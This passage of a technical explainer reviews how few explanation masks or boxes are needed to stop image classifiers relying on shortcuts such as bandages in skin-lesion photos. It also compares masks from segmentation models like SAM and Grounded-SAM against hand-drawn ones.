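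Convolutional networks have less trouble with movement because they apply the same filters across the whole image. But they aren't linear, so their gradients differ from one image to the next. A small example shows the difficulty. Let *b* be 1 if a photograph has a bandage and *s* be 1 if it is brightly lit, and let a network have two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; b + s - 1.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; b - s - 0.5)$$

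The malignancy score is the lesion's contribution minus 6*h*₁ and 6*h*₂.

| Photograph | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Effect on score | Gradient for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandage, bright | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | −6, through *h*₁ |
| Bandage, dim | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | −6, through *h*₂ |
| No bandage, bright | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bandage, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the corrected photographs are bright, training can satisfy the penalty by cutting off *h*₁, but the bandage still lowers the score by 3 in every dim photograph. Correcting photographs without a bandage achieves even less, because their gradient is already zero. About three quarters of the photographs in the skin-lesion training set have no bandage, so a developer who corrects images at random could spend much of the annotation budget on photographs that do little to reduce the model's reliance on bandages.

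The corrected images should contain the shortcut and cover the main conditions in which it appears. For example, they should show bandages of different colours and sizes, in different positions, beside both pale and dark lesions. The number needed depends more on how varied the shortcut is than on the size of the training set.

### What the theory guarantees

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out when feedback on reasons should reduce a model's errors. They use an explanation loss, which is zero when the model's explanation of an image meets the annotator's requirement and positive otherwise. Training considers only models whose average explanation loss on *k* corrected images is at most *τ*, and picks the one with the fewest errors on *n* labelled images. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen model *h* satisfies

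$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

The first term is the error of the best model that meets the requirement with a little room to spare. The second accounts for how many different models training can choose from. *R* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. The third term accounts for the chance that the labelled sample is unrepresentative. The quantity *ε* limits how much higher the average explanation loss could be on new images than on the corrected ones.

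Corrections help by ruling out models, which makes the second term smaller. But if the annotator's requirement is wrong or too strict, it also rules out good models, and the first term grows.

The formula also shows why each extra correction helps less than the one before. For an explanation loss between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, the square root in *ε* is 0.30 with 25 corrected images, 0.15 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many images. The other part of *ε* is added to this and can be very large for a flexible network, so the bound is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many masks to buy.

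The guarantee's assumptions also fit the shortcut problem badly. Pukdee and colleagues assume that the labelled and corrected images are independent random draws from the same distribution as the images the model will meet in use, but a shortcut causes harm when that distribution changes. The guarantee also covers only averages. In the skin-lesion training set, bandaged malignant lesions make up 10 of 3,600 images, so a model that broke the requirement on all 10 and on no other images would have an average explanation loss below 0.003.

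For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculated how much the corrections help. They assumed that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the model's gradient points within some angle of the right one. With many input dimensions, the complexity term is multiplied by roughly the sine of that angle. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.17, so the model needs only about 3% as many labels to keep that term the same size.

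The result for networks with one hidden layer has much stricter conditions. Its bound improves on the ordinary one only if the gradient is within 2*B*/(3*m*) of the right one, where *m* is the number of hidden units and *B* limits the total size of their output weights. With 100 units and a *B* of 10, the tolerance is 0.067. The match must also hold almost everywhere, including on images nobody corrected. In the example with two hidden units, the match would fail on the dim photographs.

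Pukdee and colleagues saw the same difference in a synthetic test where they gave models the exact gradient of the target function at 20 points. These gradients fixed the linear model's slope, leaving only a constant to learn, and its error fell sharply. For a two-layer network, they compared two methods. The first added a gradient penalty to the loss, much as Ross and colleagues do. The second, which also used 1,000 unlabelled points, brought the network's gradients at new points closer to the correct ones than the first did.

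In that second method, a teacher network learns to imitate the current model on the unlabelled points while meeting the requirement at the 20 corrected ones. The model then trains on the existing labels and the teacher's predictions, and the two steps repeat. Most developers have plenty of unlabelled images, so this could be a cheap way to get more out of a few corrections. But the method is untested on images here, since the other experiments used online comments and reviews.

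### Boxes on 1% of the images

Rao and colleagues tested small amounts of feedback on ordinary photographs, using PASCAL VOC's existing boxes. With boxes on only 1% of the training images, or 25 photographs, attribution share rose by up to 23.0 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3. Results with boxes on 10% of the images were very similar to those with boxes on all of them.

"Up to" describes the best case here, because Rao and colleagues trained each configuration with three guidance weights and compared the best trade-offs among all saved checkpoints. The gain also depends on the measure. With 25 boxed images, intersection over union, which is higher when a map fills more of the box, rose by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5. A few boxes moved attribution onto the objects but barely improved how well the maps matched the boxes.

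On Waterbirds-100, drawing boxes on a random 1% of the training images also raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. That is a useful gain for so little annotation, but it removed less than a quarter of the errors on waterbirds on land. Accuracy over all test images rose only from 68.7% to 71.2%. When the task was to classify the background instead, the L1 loss raised worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

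The maps therefore improved far more than the predictions for the worst group did. The two gains come from different datasets, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, but Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar gap when they measured attribution and accuracy on the same images. Judged by the maps alone, 250 boxed images were practically as good as 2,500 on PASCAL VOC, but that result doesn't show that either number would fix the predictions for a worst group. Rao and colleagues used only 1% of the boxes on Waterbirds-100, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining error more boxes would remove.

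### A few dozen masks on decoy images

Friedrich and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of masks. They took random subsets of the masks for Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, each with 60,000 training images, and trained a small convolutional network five times for each subset size. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for all six methods. To overcome the shortcut, RRR, the input-gradient penalty, needed masks for only a few dozen images, less than 0.1% of the training set.

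These shortcuts vary little. The square is always the same size and has one of ten shades and one of four positions, which gives only 40 combinations. Even so, 36 random masks would cover only about 24 of them on average, so the network must have extended the correction to combinations it had no masks for. A real bandage can vary in colour, shape, texture and position, and could require many more masks. Friedrich and colleagues didn't repeat the test on their skin-lesion photographs because they suspected those contained other shortcuts.

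Altered copies needed far more feedback than RRR did. One likely reason is that the original images stay in the training set, where the square still predicts the label. Thirty-six altered copies among 60,000 originals contribute very little to the average loss, and a network can memorise them, as the Waterbirds network did with its 56 waterbirds on land. A guidance loss such as RRR's has its own weight, which the developer can raise when there are few masks.

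The developer can also show the corrected images more often. Koebler and colleagues put 8 corrected images in every training batch beside 64 ordinary ones, repeating the corrected images where necessary. With 3,600 training images, an epoch has about 56 such batches, so each of 25 corrected images would appear about 18 times, rather than once if they were mixed in at random. The network may learn to satisfy the penalty only on those 25 images. A developer can check for this by measuring attribution share on marked images not used in training.

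### Feedback on only two explanations

The least feedback anyone has tried is probably two explanation maps, one good and one bad. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) tested this in *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* on 3,200 chest X-rays in four classes: COVID, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal. For comparison, they cite an earlier project that collected region annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays.

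Their method multiplies each X-ray by its Grad-CAM map, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible. It then measures how far the result is from the good example and from the bad one, and adds this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \max(d_{i,\text{good}} - d_{i,\text{bad}} + 1,\; 0)$$

An X-ray at a distance of 5 from the good example and 4 from the bad one adds 2 to the loss. If training changes those distances to 3 and 4.5, the X-ray adds nothing. No one marks any regions, but the loss includes a term for every training image.

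The maps barely improved, and the classifier got worse. Activation recall, the average brightness of the map inside the region radiologists had marked as relevant, rose from 0.685 to 0.705. Overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0%, which is 32 more errors on the 800 test images. Accuracy fell most on COVID X-rays, from 92.5% to 85.5%, but rose on normal X-rays from 93.0% to 95.5%.

Many of the X-rays contain text, marks or timestamps, and Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original model may have used them. If it did, a successful correction would explain some of the lost accuracy. Hagos and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no test set without such marks. The gain in activation recall is weak evidence of a correction, because a map that highlighted the entire X-ray would get a perfect score.

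Even the saving in annotation work is uncertain. Hagos and colleagues chose the two examples by activation recall, which requires masks of the relevant regions. A developer without masks would have to look through many maps to find a good and a bad one. The loss also compares every patient with the same two X-rays, so an image can be far from the good example just because the body shape or exposure differs. Two examples can't cover the range of conditions that a nonlinear model needs, and these results provide no evidence that they can.

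### Fewer training images altogether

Feedback on reasons might also reduce the number of images a developer has to label. Tao and Shokri claim savings of 3 to 10 times. In their main tests every training image has an explanation, so the savings are in the size of the training set, not in the share of it that someone corrects.

The method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second blanks out everything except the region the annotator marked and runs the resulting image through the network's convolutional layers. An extra layer then learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the marked region.

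The claimed savings come from tests on two sets of simple drawings. In the first, models classify triangles as pointing up or down. The second, Fox vs Cat, has "foxes" with triangular heads and "cats" with round ones. Tao and Shokri trained 30 models for each setting. The table compares the costs of training sets that gave similar average accuracy, using Amazon's prices of 1.2 cents per label and 3.6 cents per box.

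| Drawings | Labels and explanations | Labels only | Saving in images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox vs Cat | 50 images, 75.0% | 500 images, 75.4% | 10 times | $2.40 against $6.00 |
| Fox vs Cat | 300 images, 84.8% | 1,000 images, 83.7% | 3.3 times | $14.40 against $12.00 |
| Fox vs Cat | 500 images, 87.4% | 1,500 images, 88.1% | 3 times | $24.00 against $18.00 |
| Triangles | 10 images, 73.2% | 50 images, 72.6% | 5 times | $0.48 against $0.60 |
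| Triangles | 50 images, 83.9% | 200 images, 82.7% | 4 times | $2.40 against $2.40 |
| Triangles | 100 images, 87.4% | 500 images, 86.3% | 5 times | $4.80 against $6.00 |

An image with both a label and a box costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as one with a label alone. Explanations therefore save money only if they cut the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. On Fox vs Cat, the reduction is smaller than that for the larger training sets, so labels alone would be cheaper. The calculation changes if images themselves are expensive or impossible to get, as with a rare disease.

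Tao and Shokri also used photographs of two bird species that look almost the same except for their beaks. With 60 training images, marking the beaks raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.0%. They had no larger set of these birds for comparison, so they couldn't measure how many labels the explanations replaced. The input-gradient penalty reached 74.9% on the birds and often did no better than labels alone on the drawings, so the savings from Tao and Shokri's method may not apply to guidance losses in general.

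In an experiment more relevant to shortcuts, Tao and Shokri added a small square to each Fox vs Cat training image, in one corner for foxes and another for cats, and tested on images without squares. With labels alone, accuracy stayed between 57% and 62% however many images they used. With explanations, it was 72.9% for 50 training images and 72.8% for 1,000. Explaining twenty times as many images therefore didn't improve accuracy, even though the same method had reached 90.3% on 1,000 images without squares. When a little feedback only partly corrects a model, more feedback of the same kind doesn't necessarily correct the rest.

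They also tried explaining only the rarer class, which made up a tenth of the training images. They then tested the models on new shapes that follow the intended rule, to see whether the models had learned it. In a Fox vs Cat set of 100 images, ten explanations raised accuracy from 57.3% to 64.2%, close to the 65.7% with all 100 explained. In a triangle set of 50 images, five explanations raised it from 57.3% to 61.8%, far below the 79.9% with all 50 explained. The rarer class is a sensible place to start when money is short, but these results don't support always stopping there.

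### Which images to correct

The chosen images should contain the shortcut, but a developer often doesn't know in advance which ones do. Koebler and colleagues look for them among the model's most confident predictions. They rank the training images by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k \hat{y}_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

In a two-class task, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. The method assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the proper evidence, so a model's predictions should have the lowest entropy on images where it can use a shortcut.

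The knee X-rays fit this assumption well. The training set has 1,000 images, with a hospital tag on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Tags appear on 56% of the images with the most confident predictions, so a selection of 256 such images contains about 143 tagged ones, compared with 64 in a random draw and 5 among the least confident predictions. At these rates, finding 25 tagged X-rays would take about 45 reviews among the most confident predictions, 100 at random, and 1,250 among the least confident, which is more than the whole training set.

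Koebler and colleagues compared the three rules by how many tags each found, not by how well the model did after retraining on each selection. A selection with more shortcuts should make a better correction set, but only if it is varied enough.

Confidence-based selection is most likely to fall short on variety. The top of the ranking may contain many near-copies of the same easy case, such as large blue bandages beside small benign lesions. It will also contain few malignant lesions with bandages, the group that most needs help. The two features point to different answers in these images, so the model may well be uncertain. This shortage is acceptable for a penalty on the bandage, which can use benign photographs, but not for a method that needs examples of the rare combination.

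The rule would fail outright in several other situations:

- The proper evidence is easier to learn than the shortcut. The confident predictions are then mostly clean images, and the shortcut decides only the borderline cases.
- The model has memorised the training set. Nearly all its predictions are then close to 0 or 1, and the ranking reflects tiny differences that may have little to do with the shortcut. Ranking with an earlier checkpoint, or ranking images the model hasn't trained on, may help.
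- Every image contains the shortcut, as in Decoy MNIST. No selection rule can raise a share that is already 100%.
- There are two shortcuts, and one is much stronger. Its images fill the top of the list and hide the other. Ranking the images again after each correction gives the weaker shortcut a chance to appear.

A safer selection would take half the images from the most confident predictions, split equally between the predicted classes, and the other half at random. The equal split matters for the knee X-rays because the tags are mostly on healthy knees, so the top of a single ranking might contain almost no arthritic ones. The random half is somewhat less efficient, but it can reveal shortcuts that make the model less confident. Once the developer knows what the shortcut looks like, choosing examples by hand to cover its colours and positions should work better than either method.

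### When to stop

These experiments don't show how many corrected images a new dataset will need, so the developer has to find the number by trial. The developer can stop before using the whole annotation budget if more corrections no longer raise worst-group accuracy.

1. Before buying any feedback, set aside tagged images for measuring progress, with at least 100 in each combination of class and shortcut. Keep a separate set for the final test, because repeated decisions based on the first set will make its score too optimistic.
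2. Correct about 25 images that contain the shortcut.
3. Retrain the original model with all the corrections so far. Do this several times with different random seeds.
4. Measure the accuracy of every group, since the worst group after retraining may not be the one that was worst before.
5. If worst-group accuracy has clearly risen, double the number of corrected images to 50, then 100, then 200. Otherwise stop.

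Doubling the number of corrected images makes sense because each extra image helps less as the total grows. Going from 25 to 50 corrections may visibly change the model, but going from 200 to 225 probably won't, and any difference the developer sees would be noise.

With 100 images in the worst group and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, which can make it hard to tell whether accuracy has "clearly risen". Comparing the same images before and after retraining is more precise. If *f* images change from wrong to right and *g* from right to wrong, the net gain is *f* − *g* images, with a standard error of roughly √(*f* + *g*) if there is no real effect. If 20 images improve and 8 get worse, the gain is 12 points with a standard error of 5.3, which is unlikely to be chance. If 10 improve and 6 get worse, the gain is 4 points with a standard error of 4, which doesn't justify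 buying another batch.

Retraining also adds noise, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points for the Energy loss on Waterbirds-100. A developer who trained only once per batch could easily mistake a lucky run for progress or stop because of an unlucky one. Averaging four runs halves this noise, and the extra computing time usually costs less than a specialist's time.

If the first batch of corrected images has no effect, the problem may be something other than the number of images. The guidance weight may be too low, the corrected images may appear too rarely in training, or they may all show the same kind of shortcut. Each of these is worth checking once with the existing masks. If worst-group accuracy still doesn't improve, another 25 masks of the same kind probably won't help.

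In the skin-lesion example, stopping at 100 masks instead of drawing all 910 would save nearly 18 hours of manual work. A plateau in accuracy is a reason to stop collecting that kind of feedback, but it doesn't show that the classifier is good enough to use. Worst-group accuracy could level off at 56%, with the classifier still missing almost half of the bandaged melanomas. Its developers would then have to try a different correction, collect more photographs of the rare group, or decide not to use it.

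## Masks from segmentation models

A segmentation model can outline the bandage in every photograph without an annotator, but it needs a prompt, usually a short text, that specifies what to outline. The procedure has four steps.

1. Name: write down the object, its parts or the shortcut.
2. Locate: a vision-language model finds the area of each image that matches the text.
3. Outline: a segmentation model turns that area into a mask.
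4. Use: the guidance loss takes this mask in place of a hand-drawn one.

A person can do the naming once for the whole training set, and software repeats the other steps for each image. A badly chosen name can therefore spoil every image, not just one as a badly located mask does.

### Early results with text prompts

An early version of the procedure had no outlining step. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, took a heatmap straight from CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Their method is called GALS. For Waterbirds they gave CLIP two prompts, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and used Grad-CAM to find which parts of each image raised the match with the text. They averaged the two 7-by-7 maps, enlarged the result to the size of the image and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. The guidance loss then penalises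 input gradients wherever CLIP saw no bird:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\left|(1-A_{id})\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_{id}}\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of images in a batch, *d* indexes pixels and *A* is CLIP's map. A pixel with a value of 1 in *A* gets no penalty, and one with a value of 0.25 gets three quarters of the full penalty. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50, and CLIP was not used after training.

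The table gives worst-group accuracy. The trained ResNet-50 results are averages of ten runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, 95% paired | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifying the birds itself | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50, no guidance | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

GALS gained 22 points when the training set had no counterexamples and 3.5 points when 5% of the images were counterexamples. CLIP was poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds, so the gain must have come from CLIP's ability to locate birds.

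Rao and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy on Waterbirds-100 with boxes on 1% of the images, although their unguided network started 9 points higher. That 1% is 48 images, and drawing 48 four-click boxes takes less than six minutes. Automatic masks save little money when a few dozen boxes would work about as well.

Besides prompts, GALS also relied on a balanced validation set. Petryk and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on about 1,200 validation images, in which each class appeared equally often on land and water. A developer whose validation images all contain the shortcut could not choose settings this way.

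Changing the prompt can change what the model learns. With the same Waterbirds-100 training images but prompts such as "a photo of a landscape", GALS raised worst-group accuracy at classifying the background from 72.9% to 80.2%. When CLIP failed to find the named object, as on some cluttered plates of food, the classifier kept using distractors. Even on Waterbirds-100, the brightest point of the guided model's explanation map fell on the bird in only 59% of images, up from 46%.

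### Outlining the parts of an object

Newer methods replace CLIP's coarse maps with outlines from segmentation models. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) outlines several parts of each object instead of the whole. Its method, CFT, uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to list features that distinguish each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird. Grounded-SAM, which combines a model that locates phrases with the segmentation model SAM, then searches each image for these features and outlines those it finds. The final mask *S* covers every pixel inside at least one outline.

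CFT compares this mask with a relevance map Φ, which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer until each patch of the image has a share. The shares are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two terms of the loss act on the map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log \Phi_p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{non-concept}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

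The first rewards relevance inside the mask, and the second penalises it outside, where |*S*| and |*S̄*| are the numbers of pixels inside and outside. A third term, the consistency loss, keeps the model's answers stable by treating its own predicted class as the correct label. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + 1.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{non-concept}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

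The reward needs a tight mask. Suppose a four-cell map is (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), the mask covers cells 1 and 2, and a bandage lies in cell 3. The weighted reward term is 0.60 and the weighted penalty is 0.28. About two thirds of their sum comes from cell 2, because it lies inside the mask and the model hardly uses it. This helps if cell 2 shows part of the lesion. But if it shows plain skin included by a loose outline, training pushes the model more strongly towards skin than away from the bandage.

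If the bandage has already led the model to call a malignant lesion benign, the consistency loss reinforces the mistake. A developer with correct labels for such images should use those instead.

### Results on five shifted test sets

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. They tested the networks on five collections that differ from ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard models get wrong, and ObjectNet varies the background, pose and viewpoint. ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and SI-Score changes an object's location, rotation and size.

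The next table compares CFT with the same loss applied to true outlines of whole objects, for a vision transformer called ViT-B.

| Test set | Original | Whole-object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test images | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
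| SI-Score, location | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Whole-object masks produced most of the improvement, accounting for 8 of the 10 points gained on ImageNet-A and 6.6 of the 7.2 on ObjectNet. Concept masks had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet images, where they raised accuracy by 1 point while whole-object masks lowered it by 1.3. Elisha and colleagues also report, without giving numbers, that prompting Grounded-SAM with just the class name worked about as well as using the true outlines. This may be the most useful result for developers, because class names add no annotation cost.

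RobustViT, an earlier method by Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, also fine-tunes a vision transformer with whole-object masks. Elisha and colleagues ran it with human masks and with masks from TokenCut, an automatic method. On the rotation test, ViT-B rose from 40.3% to 51.7% with human masks, 50.3% with automatic ones and 52.2% with CFT. Across three transformers and the three SI-Score tests, human masks beat automatic ones by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. That is a small gain for the work of drawing 1,500 polygons by hand, which takes about 33 hours and costs $390 at the crowd rate used earlier.

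Accuracy also improved on the 500 classes that CFT never trained on. Averaged over four networks, ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 7.3 points for the trained classes and 8.0 for the others. ImageNet-R accuracy rose by 4.5 points for the trained classes and 2.5 for the others.

Removing parts of the loss shows what each one contributes. These are again accuracies for ViT-B, from a separate set of runs.

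| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5% | 16.1% | 33.8% |
| Full CFT | 82.6% | 24.1% | 36.3% |
| Without the reward inside the mask | 81.3% | 24.1% | 34.4% |
| Without the penalty outside it | 82.5% | 19.1% | 35.1% |
| Without the consistency loss | 79.8% | 18.0% | 34.3% |

On ImageNet-A, dropping the reward made no difference, while dropping the penalty lost 5 of the 8 points. This fits the earlier results on decoy images, where penalties generally worked better against a known shortcut. On art and cartoons, where backgrounds are often plain, the reward mattered more than the penalty.

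It is safer to compare these scores only within one experiment. The main comparison of methods gives CFT's accuracy with ViT-B on ImageNet-R as 48.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, but the comparison with whole-object masks gives 36.7%, and chance can't explain a gap of 12 points. None of the five test sets isolates a single shortcut or labels which images contain one. The results therefore show that the models were more accurate on unfamiliar images in general, but they don't measure worst-group accuracy.

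### The inputs behind 1,500 images

The figure of 1,500 excludes the images that Elisha and colleagues used to choose the concepts. They took 30 images per class, 15,000 in all, and kept a concept only if Grounded-SAM found it in at least 15% of its class's images. This left 1,852 concepts, or nearly four per class. The images need class labels, but nobody has to draw on them, so a developer with a large labelled collection can do the same with some extra computing. For a rare disease, there may not be 30 spare images per class.

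The concepts also had to overlap with a mask of the whole class object, with an intersection over union of at least 20%. Drawing such masks for 15,000 images would take 329 hours at 79 seconds each, which would defeat the purpose of the method. Every concept that passed the first filter also passed this one, so the same concepts would have been kept without it.

Skipping the selection lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 27.9% to 26.0%. Looser thresholds (5% for occurrence and 10% for overlap) gave 25.1%, which is odd because a lightly filtered list should contain less noise than an unfiltered one. These results give little reason to tune the thresholds.

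Empty masks are a more practical concern. A concept appeared in 29% of the images on average, so if each class has four concepts that appear independently, roughly a quarter of the images would have no mask. For those images, the penalty would cover the whole picture and teach the model to ignore the object along with everything else. A developer should count the empty masks before training and leave those images out.

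### When Segment Anything masks made training worse

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, judged ready-made masks much less favourably. They compared SAM's masks with masks learned during training by a small network, the masker. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between two steps. First, the masker learns to select a small, smooth region from which the classifier can recognise the image, but without which it cannot. Then the classifier trains on the labels and on a guidance loss that matches its Grad-CAM map to this region.

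In their first test, they blurred everything outside the mask and gave the image to classifiers they had already trained, without retraining them. On VOC2007, a collection of everyday photographs, a standard network correctly classified 85.4% of the original images, 80.0% of those blurred outside SAM's masks and 85.9% of those blurred outside the learned masks. On LabelMe, a similar collection, the figures were 80.8%, 75.1% and 81.1%. Blurring outside SAM's masks evidently removed information the classifier needed.

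The second test used the masks to guide training. As a control, it also used each image's brightness as a mask, so the classifier learned to look at light areas.

| Mask used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| SAM | 85.5% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Learned masker | 86.9% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that outside masks improve on no guidance, but their accuracy figures point the other way for SAM. Its masks lowered accuracy on all three collections, and on a fourth, Caltech101, where every method scored above 99.7%. Brightness did better than SAM on all four. A mask that contains no information about objects is a low bar, and SAM's masks failed to clear it. (The figures for no guidance are identical to those for DRE, an earlier method from which ALIGN borrows part of its loss, so they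 may not come from a separate run.)

These results look hard to reconcile with CFT's, perhaps because CFT made its masks from named features, while Hong and colleagues used SAM without a prompt. Unprompted, SAM outlines whatever regions it finds, and in a photograph of dogs that they show, the mask mostly covers the surroundings. Training on such a mask penalises the model for relying on the dogs.

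The test images also differ. The comparison with SAM used photographs from the same collections as the training set, where background cues still predict the label. CFT's whole-object masks lowered accuracy in that setting too, by 1.3 points, but raised it by 8 points on ImageNet-A. Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on unfamiliar collections, but not the version with SAM's masks, so it is unclear whether that version would also have improved there. The findings therefore don't conflict, and together they suggest that a developer should always tell a segmentation model which object matters before using its masks.

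The learned masker isn't a safe replacement when there is a strong shortcut. It learns from the classifier and the training labels, and in the skin-lesion set a bandage is a small, smooth region that lets the classifier confidently predict "benign". The masker could easily outline the bandage, and training on that mask would make the model rely on it even more. ALIGN's results on unfamiliar images were mixed. In VLCS, a benchmark of four image collections, it beat standard training on 8 of 12 pairs of training and test collections. In a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, it did so on only 6 of 12 pairs.

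### Masking the image instead of retraining

A developer can also apply the mask to the image itself, without changing the model. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called OCCAM. A segmentation model outlines every object in the image. For each outline, OCCAM paints the rest of the image grey, crops to the object and has CLIP classify the result. It must then select the crop that shows the object that matters.

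The table gives results for two ways of choosing a crop. The first picks the crop on which five CLIP models are most certain on average. The second picks the crop that gives the true label the highest probability, which is possible only in an experiment because it requires knowing that label. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars columns show worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars tests whether a model can classify a car when its surroundings don't match, and ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other classes.

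| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| Crop picked by certainty | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Crop picked with the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% |

The 96.0% measures the quality of the outlines, and a working system couldn't reach it this way. True outlines of the birds gave 96.7%, so better outlines could add less than a point. Choosing the right outline can add up to 9 points on Waterbirds, and on ImageNet-9 the practical method selected outlines so poorly that it did worse than using no mask.

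Masking the input can also show whether a background shortcut is causing a model's errors. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals against typical and unusual backgrounds, and CLIP was 15 points less accurate on the unusual ones. With the backgrounds removed, it was still 8.5 points less accurate. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that many of the photographs with unusual backgrounds are harder to classify. A developer can run the same check before paying for feedback. If accuracy on the failing group barely rises when the suspected region is masked, retraining the model to ignore that region probably won't help much.

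Masking the skin lesion images has drawbacks as a permanent repair. Painting over a bandage leaves a bandage-shaped grey patch, and a model trained on such images could learn to associate grey patches with benign lesions. Cropping to the lesion removes the patch but hides how large the lesion is, which a dermatologist may want to know. The segmentation model would also have to run on every new photograph, whereas a retrained classifier runs on its own.

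A third use of the mask is to make new training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, cut out the foreground, fill the hole it leaves, and combine foregrounds with backgrounds from other images. As with the grey patch, filling the hole matters because the outline of a missing bird could reveal the class. They report that the method works even when every training image follows the shortcut, and that it consistently beat earlier methods on tasks with misleading backgrounds.

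### Models that take a concept's name

SAM 3 outlines objects from a phrase, so one model can do what Grounded-SAM does with two. The experiments above used older models, but they suggest where a newer one could help. Sharper edges would add little, since automatic outlines already came within a point of true ones on Waterbirds. Picking the right outline matters more. OCCAM outlined every object and then lost most of its accuracy in choosing among the crops, and SAM's unprompted masks made training worse. Naming the object in a phrase could avoid that choice, if the model finds the object.

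A developer who knows about the bandages could also name the shortcut directly, prompting for "bandage" and penalising what the model outlines, whereas GALS and CFT name the object and penalise everything else. If that worked, one pass over the 3,600 skin photographs would supply both the presence tags and the outlines. Checking 910 masks at 4 seconds each would take about an hour and cost $12, compared with 4.5 hours and $54 for tagging the photographs and drawing the masks with SAM's help. That estimate assumes few corrections, and SAM 3's small savings on food and drink are a reason to doubt it for unfamiliar subjects.

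When a segmentation model is prompted for a shortcut such as a bandage, it makes sense to keep only the confident outlines. If the model misses a bandage, that photograph contributes no correction, which matters little if hundreds of others do, but if it outlines part of the lesion as a bandage, training penalises evidence the classifier needs. When the prompt is for the lesion, a missed or incomplete outline is the greater danger, because the penalty covers everything outside the mask.

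### Where outlines cannot help

An outline separates a shortcut from the evidence only if they occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on race to estimate people's ages, when both show in the same face. Ink drawn across a lesion is a similar problem because a mask over the ink also covers the skin beneath it. Naming parts, as CFT does, helps when the shortcut is on one part of the object and the evidence is on another. A concept direction is better suited to a tint over the whole photograph, which has no outline.

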